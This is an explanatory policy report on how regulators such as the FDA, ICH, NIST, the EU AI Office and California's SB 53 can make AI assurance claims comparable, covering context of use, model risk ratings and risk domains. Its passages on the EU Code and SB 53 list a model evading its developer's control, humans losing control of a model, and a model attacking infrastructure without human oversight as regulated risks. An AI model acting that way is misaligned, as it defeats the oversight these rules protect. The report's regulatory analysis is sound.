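# What regulators can ask sponsors to document so that AI assurance claims can be compared

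## What makes two assurance claims comparable?

An AI assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a named version of an AI system meets a stated criterion for a stated use. The idea comes from safety-critical engineering, where operators of railways, nuclear sites and offshore platforms have long written "safety cases" for their regulators. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the parts of such a case: claims about the properties a system needs, evidence recorded while it was built and used, and arguments that link the two. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim.

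In this report, a sponsor is any organisation that puts an AI system, or evidence produced with one, before a regulator and answers for the claims made about it. The term comes from drug regulation. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), uses it for whoever starts and takes responsibility for a clinical investigation, whoever applies to market a drug, and the "requestors" in the rules for some over-the-counter medicines. This report uses the term more broadly because the same role exists outside drug law under other names, such as "provider" in the EU's AI Act. The definition includes evidence because a drug company may use AI only to sort side-effect reports or choose manufacturing conditions, in which case the product is a drug and the AI claim concerns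 the data about it. The FDA's pages often use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because US federal agencies have adopted the new term under an executive order, as FDA (2026) explains.

A regulator can judge a single claim by asking whether the evidence supports it, but several ordinary tasks require comparing claims. Under the FDA's draft, sponsors should bring stricter evidence where the risk from the AI model is greater, and officials can hardly apply that rule evenly unless they can compare submissions. Reusing evidence also requires comparison. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, would let a company reuse evidence from elsewhere only where the system's configuration, data, permissions, workflow and acceptance criteria are sufficiently aligned with the new case. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*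 (2026) lists a need for machine-readable findings that can be compared across engagements in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under official supervision. It bases this need on the AI Act's procedures and on its authors' own work as testers in a pilot.

Even claims about a single system may need comparing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, describes a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board while a penetration-testing team looks only for familiar software weaknesses. Neither group notices that a malicious sensor feed could make the robot move dangerously, and the gap is harder to see because each group uses its own vocabulary and metrics.

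Suppose two sponsors each report that their software is "95% accurate". Sponsor A's software flags possible melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. A tested it on patients already referred to a specialist, one in five of whom had melanoma, and counted every disagreement with the biopsy as an error. Sponsor B's software sorts incoming reports of drug side effects into serious and not serious. One report in twenty is serious, and B counted an error only when a human reviewer later corrected the label.

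Among 1,000 of A's patients, 95% accuracy means 50 errors. If all 50 are false alarms, the software found every melanoma, but if all are misses, it overlooked a quarter of the 200 patients who had one. B's figure is even less informative, because a program that marked every report "not serious" would also be right 950 times in 1,000, and any mistake that reviewers didn't catch is counted as correct.

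### The general form of a testable claim

Both sponsors could repair their claims by filling in the same sentence:

> When version V is used for C under operating conditions E, failure F occurs at a rate of at most p, with a stated level of confidence, based on evidence D.

C is the context of use, the specific role and scope of the system in answering a question or making a decision. E is the operating envelope: the inputs, users, settings, permissions and system versions within which the sponsor says the claim holds. The sentence stays close to the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of a claim, a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a clearly defined property, and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. It adds the use and the evidence, which the standard treats separately. Filled in, the two claims might look like this:

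| Part | Sponsor A | Sponsor B |
|---|---|---|
| Version (V) | Release 3.1, with camera app and alarm threshold frozen | Release 12, with prompt and word lists frozen |
| Use (C) | Helps a dermatologist decide which referred patients to see first | Decides which reports a safety officer reads within a day |
| Envelope (E) | Adults, clinic cameras, the next 12 months | Reports in English from doctors, the next 6 months |
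| Failure (F) | No flag on a melanoma that biopsy confirms | "Not serious" on a report that two reviewers, blind to the label, call serious |
| Rate (p) | 5% of melanomas | 1% of serious reports |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Evidence (D) | 59 consecutive melanomas, no misses | 299 consecutive serious reports, none mislabelled |

B now has the smaller failure rate, but that does not make its software better, because the two claims concern different uses. More documentation alone could not rank them. Somebody would first have to judge how many late side-effect reports are as harmful as one late melanoma. Drug regulators face the same limit. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing*, a legal commentary on the FDA's policy for alternatives to animal tests, describes the regulator's problem as finding the model, or combination of models, whose evidence suits the decision at hand, rather than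 one that is best for every decision. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a research proposal for evaluators, has them record the empirical claim separately from the decision it informs.

If trials are independent and representative of the envelope, a system that fails at rate p gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p, this probability must be no more than 5%, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which gives the sample sizes in the table. A failure rate of at most 10% can be supported by 29 trials without a failure, but a rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995. Two sponsors who both report "no failures in testing" may therefore have evidence for very different maximum failure rates.

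A statement that lacks one of the parts may still be true, but nobody else can test it. Without the version, a second tester does not know what to run, and "the model" is too vague. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a voluntary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, leaving out the classifiers that often screen its output. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed evaluation method not yet validated in practice, evaluates the configured system, which is the model plus its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. A failure rate measured with output screening switched on does not apply to the model alone.

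Leave out the use, and there is no way to settle which failures matter. A missed melanoma costs a few days if the software only orders a queue, and could cost a life if it sends people home. (In the FDA's draft framework, too, sponsors define the context of use before they assess risk.)

If an assurance claim does not state the conditions it covers, no result can refute it. The sponsor can dismiss any failure as a case the software was never meant for, and can extend any success to new hospitals, new languages or next year's data. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate that the probability of failure stays below a preset bound within a stated domain of inputs. The certificate does not cover inputs outside that domain, so the running system needs some way to detect them.

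Assurance claims can't be compared if they don't define the failure, as the melanoma figures showed. They also need a failure rate, because "rarely fails" fits almost any result. If the sponsor gives a rate but no confidence, readers can't tell whether it ran ten trials without a failure or ten thousand. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* requires evaluators to specify the uncertainty, the minimum sample and any fallback claim before they look at the final results. A sponsor who sets the threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the system passed.

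The damage done by missing evidence is the hardest to see. A system with a true failure rate of one in ten has about a 5% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. If a sponsor ran that test twenty times, on fresh cases each time, there would be a 62% chance of at least one clean run, and a regulator who saw only that run could not tell that there had been others.

Some good claims have no rate. Srivastava gives the example of a server-side check that rejects any refund over the limit, whatever the model writes. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and the evidence is an inspection of the check plus attempts to get past it.

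Many published statements fall well short of either kind. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), a program picked out 178 statements as candidate safety claims, and three of the paper's authors kept 56 of them by majority vote. The program was meant only to propose candidates, so some of the 122 rejections reflect its selection rather than the developers' writing.

### Prescriptive and non-prescriptive requirements

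A regulator can ask for the missing parts through a prescriptive requirement, which sets the technical method, or a non-prescriptive one, which sets the questions a sponsor must answer and lets the sponsor choose the method.

Many FDA regulations refer to "animal" studies, a prescriptive wording that, read literally, gives sponsors only one kind of test to run. In September 2026 the agency issued a rule that replaces the word with "nonclinical", which National Law Review reports covers cell-based assays, organ chips and computer models as well as animal tests. Sponsors must still show what the drug did in tests outside the clinic, but they choose the test and must defend that choice. The change takes effect on 4 February 2027 unless significant objections lead the FDA to withdraw it.

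Kapusta and colleagues follow the non-prescriptive pattern for AI, in which developers must assess risk but choose the technique themselves. The FDA's draft guidance also doesn't endorse a particular AI approach. ICO's guidance, which is under review after a change in UK data law, contrasts this kind of goal-based assurance with older one-size-fits-all standards for how to build a system. Both types of rule have weaknesses. An immediate problem with leaving the method open is that when two sponsors choose different tests, their results can differ because the systems differ or because the tests do, and it is impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

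### Four senses of "comparable"

People who call two claims comparable may mean that they have the same format, define their terms the same way, use the same test, or reach the same result. Documentation rules can ensure that the format and definitions match, but they can only help with the test and the result.

A common format is the easy part of making claims comparable, because a regulator can get one by issuing a form. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) set out to provide templates for documenting datasets and models in a "comparable, consistent way". In the fuller draft that followed, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend common conventions for content, structure and format, including a machine-readable version. Software can then put A's 95% and B's 95% side by side, but the shared format will make the two figures look more alike than they are.

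Accountants have already faced the problem of terms that mean different things to different companies. *Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a staff paper for the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), mentions media companies that list "programming assets" in their accounts. The heading could include or exclude inventories, and the companies did not always explain which. A published definition, or a requirement that companies state their own, solves that problem, but items that fit the same definition can still differ. Two airlines can mean the same thing by "aircraft", but if one flies freight and the other passengers, or one flies long routes and the other short ones, their planes lose value at different rates. The paper quotes the accounting framework's warning that "Comparability is not uniformity" and concludes that readers need to see differences as well as similarities.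 For AI claims, much of the difference lies in the context of use.

Two tests are the same if they use the same inputs, scoring and conditions. A regulator who lets sponsors choose their own methods cannot make their tests the same by asking for documents, because the documents will record whatever test each sponsor chose. Good records can let someone else run one sponsor's test on a competitor's software, and Amironesei and Dunietz list easier repetition of tests among the possible effects of documentation. But running the test also requires access. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* sets aside claims that outsiders cannot check by prompting a model, because the claims depend on hidden internal information, on an isolated component such as a guardrail, or on an evaluation that nobody can reproduce through the model's ordinary interface. Outsiders cannot run the tests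 behind those claims, even with a perfect description of them.

Two runs have the same result when they support the same conclusion, whether they test two systems or one system twice. Documentation rules cannot make results the same, and should not be meant to, since a worse system should get a worse result. But records let a reader check which conclusions the results support. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) audits 124 evaluations from Inspect Evals, a community collection for a testing framework that the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs developed. The audit is based on the principle that rerunning code is not the same as re-establishing a claim. A claim about which system ranks first, for example, differs from a claim about the full ranking. If a rerun leaves the winner in place but swaps third and fourth, it still supports the first-place sponsor's claim but no longer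 supports the third-place sponsor's.

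## What must a context of use say?

To compare claims such as those about the melanoma software and the side-effect sorter, a regulator first needs each sponsor to describe the job its software does. The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug regulation has sponsors do this in three steps, by stating a question of interest, defining the AI model's context of use, and rating the model's risk. Four later steps cover planning, running, documenting and judging the tests.

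The agency announced the draft in the Federal Register (2025) on 7 January 2025. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026), a review of how institutions treat AI-generated health evidence, it was still a draft in September 2026. No final version appears to have followed by early December, and the FDA's page for the document still marks it "Not for implementation". Even a final version would only make recommendations, and sponsors could use another approach that satisfies the underlying statutes and regulations. It is unclear when the FDA will finalize the draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the commissioner who had championed AI and the agency's chief AI officer had both left. Tala Fakhouri, a named contact on the draft who now works at the research contractor Parexel, said it was unclear who led the FDA's agency-wide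 AI work.

The draft covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery. It also leaves out internal uses, such as drafting a submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Baser points out that this excludes most of the AI projects drug companies have announced.

### The question, and the model's part in answering it

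The FDA illustrates the steps with two invented products. Drug A, still in development, can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some had a low risk of the reaction. For the next trial the sponsor wants to monitor low-risk participants as outpatients. The question of interest is which participants are low-risk.

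Drug B is an injectable medicine already in commercial production and sold in multi-dose vials. Its manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from camera images. The question is whether the vials meet the specification for fill volume.

Someone could answer either question without AI, so the context of use should say what the model contributes. The FDA asks sponsors to describe the model's role and scope there: what they will model, how they will use the output, and whether other information will help answer the question. Drug A's model sorts participants into low-risk and high-risk groups using their baseline characteristics and lab values (its role), and nothing else enters the decision to send someone home (its scope). Drug B's model checks for deviations in volume, but staff also measure the fill volume in a representative sample from each batch, so the manufacturer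 does not release vials based on the model's output alone.

A shorter description, such as "predicts adverse reactions to Drug A", would be accurate but nearly useless. It omits that no doctor or second test checks the prediction before the participant goes home, which is the fact that matters most to a regulator.

### The two ratings behind model risk

In the FDA's draft, model risk combines two factors. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to all the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm a wrong answer could cause, given its severity and probability. Model risk therefore describes a particular use of the model rather than the model itself, so the same software can be low-risk for one task and high-risk for another.

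Sponsors rate the two factors independently. When they rate the consequence, they are supposed to ignore the context of use and consider only what happens if the overall decision is wrong. The draft doesn't explain why, but without this rule Drug B's manufacturer could argue that batch sampling both reduces the model's influence and makes a wrong decision less serious. One safeguard would then lower both ratings, although an underfilled vial would do as much damage as before. Independence also helps with comparison, because two sponsors with the same question should reach the same consequence rating whatever models they use. Any difference in their model risk should then come from how heavily they rely on the model.

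For Drug A, influence is high because the model is the sole basis for the decision. Consequence is also high because a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment, so the model risk is high. For Drug B, consequence is also high. A badly filled vial may not yield the labelled amount, or staff may pool several vials to make up one dose, and either can lead to a medication error. But the batch measurements make the model's influence low, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

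Changing a single fact changes these results. The table adds two variants to the FDA's examples, rated by the same reasoning.

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, model alone (FDA) | High | High | High |
| Drug A, with a separate clinical assessment that carries most of the weight | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B, with batch samples (FDA) | Low | High | Medium |
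| Drug B, without batch samples | High | High | High |

The rating affects how much evidence the sponsor must provide. For certain low-risk models, the FDA may request minimal information about the model, its data, its training and its evaluation. For high-risk models, it may request everything on its list and more, with stricter acceptance criteria described in more detail. Drug A's sponsor would have to provide less after adding the clinical assessment, but the draft doesn't specify how much less because it gives no separate rule for medium risk. A sponsor can also add other evidence later, since this is one of the FDA's remedies if tests leave the model's credibility in doubt. Doing so reduces the model's influence.

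That incentive is mostly healthy because it rewards sponsors for depending less on the model, but it works only if the added check catches the model's errors. Suppose Drug B's staff measure 50 vials per batch. If a faulty nozzle misfills one vial in ten, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including a bad one. If it misfills one in a thousand, the chance is about 5%, and the camera system is nearly the only safeguard. The FDA rates the model's influence as low without giving a sample size.

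The added check in Drug A has a different weakness, which is that the clinician may miss the same participants as the model. Suppose the model misses 10% of high-risk participants, a clinician misses 20%, and participants go home only if both call them low-risk. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 2%. If the clinician relies on the same lab values and overlooks the same people, they could together miss as many as 10%, no better than the model alone. A context of use that mentions "independent verification" therefore needs to specify what the check can detect and what information it uses.

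### No preferred technique, but questions about the technique

The FDA does not endorse any specific AI approach, but it asks sponsors to describe, "as applicable", the model's architecture, its features (the measured properties it uses, such as age or a lab value), its parameters, and their reasons for choosing the approach. This request is consistent with the FDA's neutrality because sponsors can provide this information for any technique.

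The burden is uneven, though, because the draft counts the weights of a neural network as parameters. A simple statistical model may have a dozen parameters, while a large language model has billions, often held by a vendor. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* that BIO, a biotechnology lobby group, told the FDA that sponsors often use models they neither own nor can fully inspect. CHPA (2025), the trade association for over-the-counter medicines, asked what documentation the agency expects for vendors' models, especially in low-risk uses. ACRO (2025), which represents clinical research companies, wanted the final text to require sponsors to disclose data, methodology and the relation between inputs and outputs, but not to require models whose workings people can interpret.

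Two sponsors with the same use could submit records with very different levels of detail because one of them rents its model. They can still describe the context of use equally well, since that requires knowing what staff do with the output rather than how the model computes it.

### An older framework from engineering

The FDA credits the ideas in its first three steps (the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk) to ASME V&V 40, a voluntary verification and validation standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Engineers wrote the standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Kuemmel et al. had already applied the framework in 2020 to models of how the body absorbs, distributes and clears drugs. ACRO asked the FDA to cite that paper.

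None of the three steps depends on AI, and regulators use the same concepts elsewhere. National Law Review reports that context of use is among the considerations in the FDA's March 2026 draft on alternatives to animal tests. A regulator can therefore ask for the same kind of statement whether a sponsor's evidence comes from AI, a conventional simulation or a cell-based test.

### The assessment table in ICH M15

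The guideline closest to the FDA's draft is M15, which is already final. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry develop common guidelines, and ICH's regulatory members adopted it on 29 January 2026. M15 covers model-informed drug development, the use of computer modelling and simulation to generate evidence about a drug, and lists AI as one method among many. The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), came into effect in the EU on 23 July. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, dates the FDA's final version of M15 to June. The guideline contains recommendations rather than law. Like the FDA's draft, it borrows from ASME V&V 40.

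Its main part is a table that sponsors fill in for each question of interest. ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) is a completed version for an imaginary drug that patients receive by infusion every four weeks, at 4 mg per kilogram of body weight. The developer wants to add a fixed dose to the label without running another clinical study.

| Field in M15 | What the sponsor enters | Entry in ICH's example |
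|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | The question that the modelling should answer | Could a fixed dose be similarly safe and effective? |
| Context of use | The model, its role, scope and data, plus other evidence | Simulates drug exposure across body weights, alongside results from earlier trials |
| Model influence | The weight of the model's results in the decision | Medium, because the trial data also contribute significantly |
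| Consequence of wrong decision | Possible harm, by severity and likelihood | Medium, because rare harm from overexposure remains possible |
| Model risk | Influence and consequence combined | Medium |
| Model impact | How far the approach departs from regulators' usual standard | High, because it replaces a clinical study |
| Technical criteria | The key criteria for the model and its results, with reasons | Simulated exposure stays close to the range from the Phase III trials |
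| Appropriateness | Why the approach suits the question | Matching exposure would support swapping one dose for the other |
| Evaluation | How the results meet the criteria | All criteria met |
| Outcome | Whether the results count as evidence on the question | Yes, they support the fixed dose |

Sponsors complete everything down to "appropriateness" when they plan the work, and add the last two entries when they submit it.

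M15 requires a written justification for every low, medium or high rating, which the FDA's draft does not spell out. ICH's example justifies a "medium" consequence rating with trial data, so a reviewer who disagrees can see which fact to dispute. At half the Phase III exposure, 95% of patients stayed within the target range for efficacy, so too low a dose would probably do little harm. Exposures up to twice the Phase III level produced no serious side effects, but the data at those levels were limited.

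Model impact has no counterpart in the FDA's three steps. It separates the danger of relying on a model from the novelty of doing so, and a use can score low on one and high on the other. In the example's acceptance criteria, ICH uses letters in place of numbers for the permitted margins, to avoid setting a precedent for other drugs, but notes that a sponsor with a higher model risk should set tighter margins.

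The two documents could lead to different risk levels from identical ratings. The FDA combines Drug B's low influence and high consequence into a medium risk. Under M15, when the two ratings differ, the more influential one may determine the result. Drug B's manufacturer could therefore decide that consequence matters more and report a high risk for the same factory.

### Two sponsors can grade the same use differently

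The FDA acknowledges that assessing model risk takes expertise and judgement, and neither document sets measurable boundaries between the grades. The sponsor makes the first assessment and has to produce less evidence if the rating is lower.

*Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2026) applies the FDA's steps to a method for running smaller clinical trials. An AI model trained on earlier data predicts how each participant would fare in the control group. Statisticians then adjust the trial's results for those predictions, which removes some of the random variation, so the trial needs fewer people. The question of interest is whether the smaller trial still has adequate power, meaning a good enough chance of detecting a real effect.

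Smith and colleagues rate the consequence of a wrong answer as low. A trial with too little power may fail to show that an effective drug works, but it remains scientifically valid, its safety protections stay in place, and the sponsor bears the loss. They rate the model's influence anywhere from low to high, depending on how many participants the sponsor cuts. (Three of the four authors work for the AI company Unlearn.AI, and the other is Fakhouri.)

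Another sponsor could follow the same instructions and reach a different rating. Suppose a hypothetical conventional trial needs 1,000 participants for 90% power, and the sponsor expects the model's predictions to have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual outcomes. Under the standard formula, the required sample shrinks by the square of the correlation, here a quarter, to 750. If the correlation turns out to be only 0.3, the trial needed 910 participants, and with 750 its power is about 84%. One sponsor could consider the loss of six percentage points minor and write "low". Another might write "medium" because the chance of missing an effective treatment has risen from 10% to 16% and, if the disease has no other treatment, patients would bear much of that loss.

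The FDA's draft does not make clear which harms count as risks. According to Al-Faruque, the Duke Margolis Institute for Health Policy told the agency that the draft's description of its scope implies a broad idea of risk, while its examples highlight harm to patients rather than to the information behind a regulatory decision. This leaves unclear whether a trial that fails without hurting anyone would count.

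Industry mainly wants more examples. CHPA wants a tiered framework or decision tree with low-, medium- and high-risk cases. ACRO wants anonymised case studies of successful and unsuccessful past submissions. The FDA should have plenty of material, since Baser says it has received more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. The drug lobby group PhRMA made a similar complaint about another FDA draft, on simulations of how drugs act on biological systems. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes PhRMA's objection that the draft discusses influence and consequence without M15's low, medium and high categories.

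Examples would reduce disagreement about ratings for uses that resemble them. FDA staff can reduce some of the remaining disagreement, because the draft encourages sponsors to discuss their ratings with the agency before testing begins. Even so, "medium" won't mean the same thing in every file. The facts behind a rating are more useful for comparison than the rating itself, because a regulator who has them can rate both sponsors' uses on the same scale.

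### Human review and linked models

Many sponsors will want to lower a model's influence by having a person review its output. Under the FDA's draft, the evaluation of such an arrangement should measure the performance of the human and the AI together, but the draft doesn't explain how much the person's involvement should reduce the rating. PhRMA asked about this, Baser reports, and ACRO asked for examples of how companies have successfully structured human oversight. CHPA raised the related case of models that inform a regulatory outcome without directly determining it.

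How far human review lowers a model's influence should depend on what the reviewer does. Suppose a doctor must sign off every discharge in the Drug A trial. If the doctor sees only the words "low risk" and has a minute to decide, the model's influence remains high. If the doctor examines the participant and records a judgement before seeing the model's output, and either the judgement or the output is enough to keep the participant in hospital, the model's influence is much lower. A sponsor could truthfully write "human in the loop" in both cases. A count of how often doctors overrule the model would help, but it needs careful interpretation, because a doctor who never overrules the model may be inattentive or may be working with a very good model.

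Systems built from several models raise another problem. PhRMA asked the FDA to define the word "model" and to explain how it will evaluate systems that contain more than one. ACRO noted that one model's output may be another's input, and that the draft doesn't specify whether sponsors should rate each model, the whole chain or both.

Suppose one model copies lab values out of clinic notes and another uses them to sort Drug A's participants. A value misread by the first model can send the wrong person home, even though that model seems to have little influence because it makes no decisions. If each model is right for 95% of participants and their errors are unrelated, both are right for only about 90%. ACRO would let sponsors choose how to combine the risks, provided they explain the choice. That suits the variety of systems, but for the same pair of models, one sponsor might report a single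 high-risk system and another might report two lower-risk models. M15 offers a better starting point, because its table is tied to a question of interest and covers whatever "model(s)" help to answer it. A sponsor can rate the models together and still describe each one separately.

### A minimum set of fields

The list below combines the FDA's three steps with M15's justified ratings, and adds the details sponsors would need to settle the questions about checks, reviewers and linked models. Neither the FDA nor ICH prescribes this list. The entries for Drug A follow the FDA's example, except for the invented release number and the unnecessary hospital stay.

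| Field | What the sponsor writes | Drug A |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The question, phrased so that someone could answer it without AI | Which participants can go home after dosing? |
| System | Every model and its version, and which one feeds which | One model, release 1.0 |
| Subjects and inputs | The people or things it assesses, and the data it uses | Trial participants; baseline characteristics and lab values |
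| Output and action | What the system produces and what staff then do | A low- or high-risk label; low-risk participants go home |
| Other evidence | Each further source, what errors it can catch, and whether it shares data with the model | None |
| Human review | Who reviews, what they see and when, and whether they can overrule | None |
| Wrong decisions | The harm from each kind of error, its likelihood, and who bears it | A life-threatening reaction at home, or an unnecessary day in hospital |
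| Ratings | Influence, consequence and overall risk, with a reason for each | High, as the model is the sole basis; high, as the reaction can kill; high overall, as both are high |

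## How should a sponsor show which risks were assessed and which were not?

Drug A's model received a single risk rating, high, which covers only the risk of a dangerous reaction at home. It doesn't cover whether the model works worse for some ethnic groups, or whether an intruder could steal the participants' lab values. Those questions belong to other risk domains, which are kinds of harm or failure that a sponsor assesses separately, such as patient injury, privacy loss or misuse. A risk level, such as the FDA's model risk, determines how much scrutiny a use needs. A regulator who knows only the level can demand strong evidence, but doesn't know which risk domains the evidence should cover.

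Sponsors who choose their own domains will tend to report the ones where they do well. Suppose ten domains matter for some class of software, and two sponsors report on three each. If both choose at random, there is a 29% chance that they share no domains, and on average they share fewer than one. If each instead chooses the domains where it does well, a regulator could receive six good results and still have no basis for comparing the products.

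Omitted domains are also hard to interpret. If a submission does not mention privacy, the sponsor may have tested it and found no problem, tested it and disliked the result, decided it was irrelevant because the software holds no personal data, or never tested it. A common list of domains makes such omissions visible, and several lists already exist.

### What three existing lists require

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists qualities of trustworthy AI rather than harms. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines seven: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. Validity is necessary for trustworthiness, so a system that does its job badly is not trustworthy even if it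 is private and fair.

NIST leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement, but it wants developers to pair every accuracy figure with a realistic test set and to document the test method. It also accepts that all seven qualities rarely apply in every setting. Its framework advises organisations to document any risks or qualities that they will not or cannot measure. The 2023 version is still current, but a revision is in progress.

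The FDA has borrowed this list. In April 2026, it sought comments on a proposed pilot in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), which endorsed AI that is "valid, safe, secure, accountable, explainable, privacy-protective, and fair". Under the heading of trustworthiness, the agency asked how to evaluate validity, safety, transparency and explainability, privacy, and fairness, but did not mention security or accountability. The FDA may have meant "data governance" to cover security, or it may have overlooked security, and the notice doesn't explain. A regulator with a fixed list can still skip entries if it isn't required to address each one.

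The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the most advanced models and the "systemic" risks they create, meaning risks that are specific to very capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Companies that sign the Code must always analyse four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
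- humans losing control of a model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

They must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

For each risk they identify, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm. They tell the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. They also give the office all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

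The company still defines its own risk tiers, provided that they are measurable and include at least one the model has not yet reached. It can express a risk estimate as a word, a matrix or a probability distribution. One company could therefore report a "moderate" cyber risk and another a 5–10% chance of €1 billion in damage, and the AI Office could not tell which risk was greater without further information.

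A signatory must always analyse cyberattacks, but it has to analyse discrimination only if its own open search identifies it as a systemic risk. Its report must describe how it searched, but the Code does not expressly require an entry for each candidate risk it dropped. In its own, broader summary, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

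The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* includes the Code's warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. But the duties behind the Code are binding. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way.

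California's SB 53 is binding law and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers a single category, "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

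- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition mixes domain and level, since theft counts only above a certain size. A model that stole $2 billion through ten thousand thefts could fall outside it, because no single theft would reach the threshold.

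Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new frontier model, they must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under that framework, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law doesn't expressly require a separate result for each of the three kinds of conduct.

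SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security and secrecy allow. Readers can then see that something is missing. But the rule does not help when the developer never did an assessment, because there is nothing to redact.

In a September 2026 dispute, a watchdog called the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The watchdog could point to a specific gap because OpenAI had named the domain beforehand, and it is much harder to challenge a company that has promised less.

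Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state risk-transparency duties for AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of the two representatives behind the bill now wants stronger state laws to survive.

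The three lists treat the same harms very differently. This table roughly maps them, and the SB 53 column assumes that the harm is large enough to fall under the law.

| Harm | NIST quality | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model works worse for one ethnic group | Fair | Open search | Not listed |
| A system leaks personal records | Privacy-enhanced | Open search | Not listed |
| A hacker directs a model in an attack on a power grid | Secure and resilient, which includes misuse | Always analysed | Not listed, because a human is in charge |
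| A model attacks a power grid without human oversight | Safe | Always analysed | Listed |
| A model manipulates millions of voters | No clear match | Always analysed | Not listed |

Two developers could both report that they had "assessed cyber risk", one under the Code and the other under SB 53, but only the first would have had to consider human hackers.

### Three permitted answers

To make omissions visible without choosing sponsors' tests, a regulator can publish a list of domains for a class of uses and require sponsors to mark each one "assessed", "not applicable" or "not assessed". None of the three frameworks requires this, although NIST's advice to document what goes unmeasured comes close.

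A sponsor that answers "assessed" describes the harm pathway, which is the series of steps from the system's behaviour to the harm. It also states who is affected, which measure it chose, what it found and what risk remains after safeguards. The pathway is especially useful for comparison because two sponsors may both say they assessed privacy when one tested whether intruders could reach its database and the other tested whether its model repeats patient records in its answers. Both tests are reasonable, but their results cannot be ranked against each other.

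A sponsor who marks a risk "not applicable" needs to give a reason that someone can check against the context of use. "The software receives no data about people" is a good reason, because an inspector can look at the inputs. "The software poses no privacy risk" is a conclusion, so the sponsor needs to list the risk under "assessed" and provide evidence.

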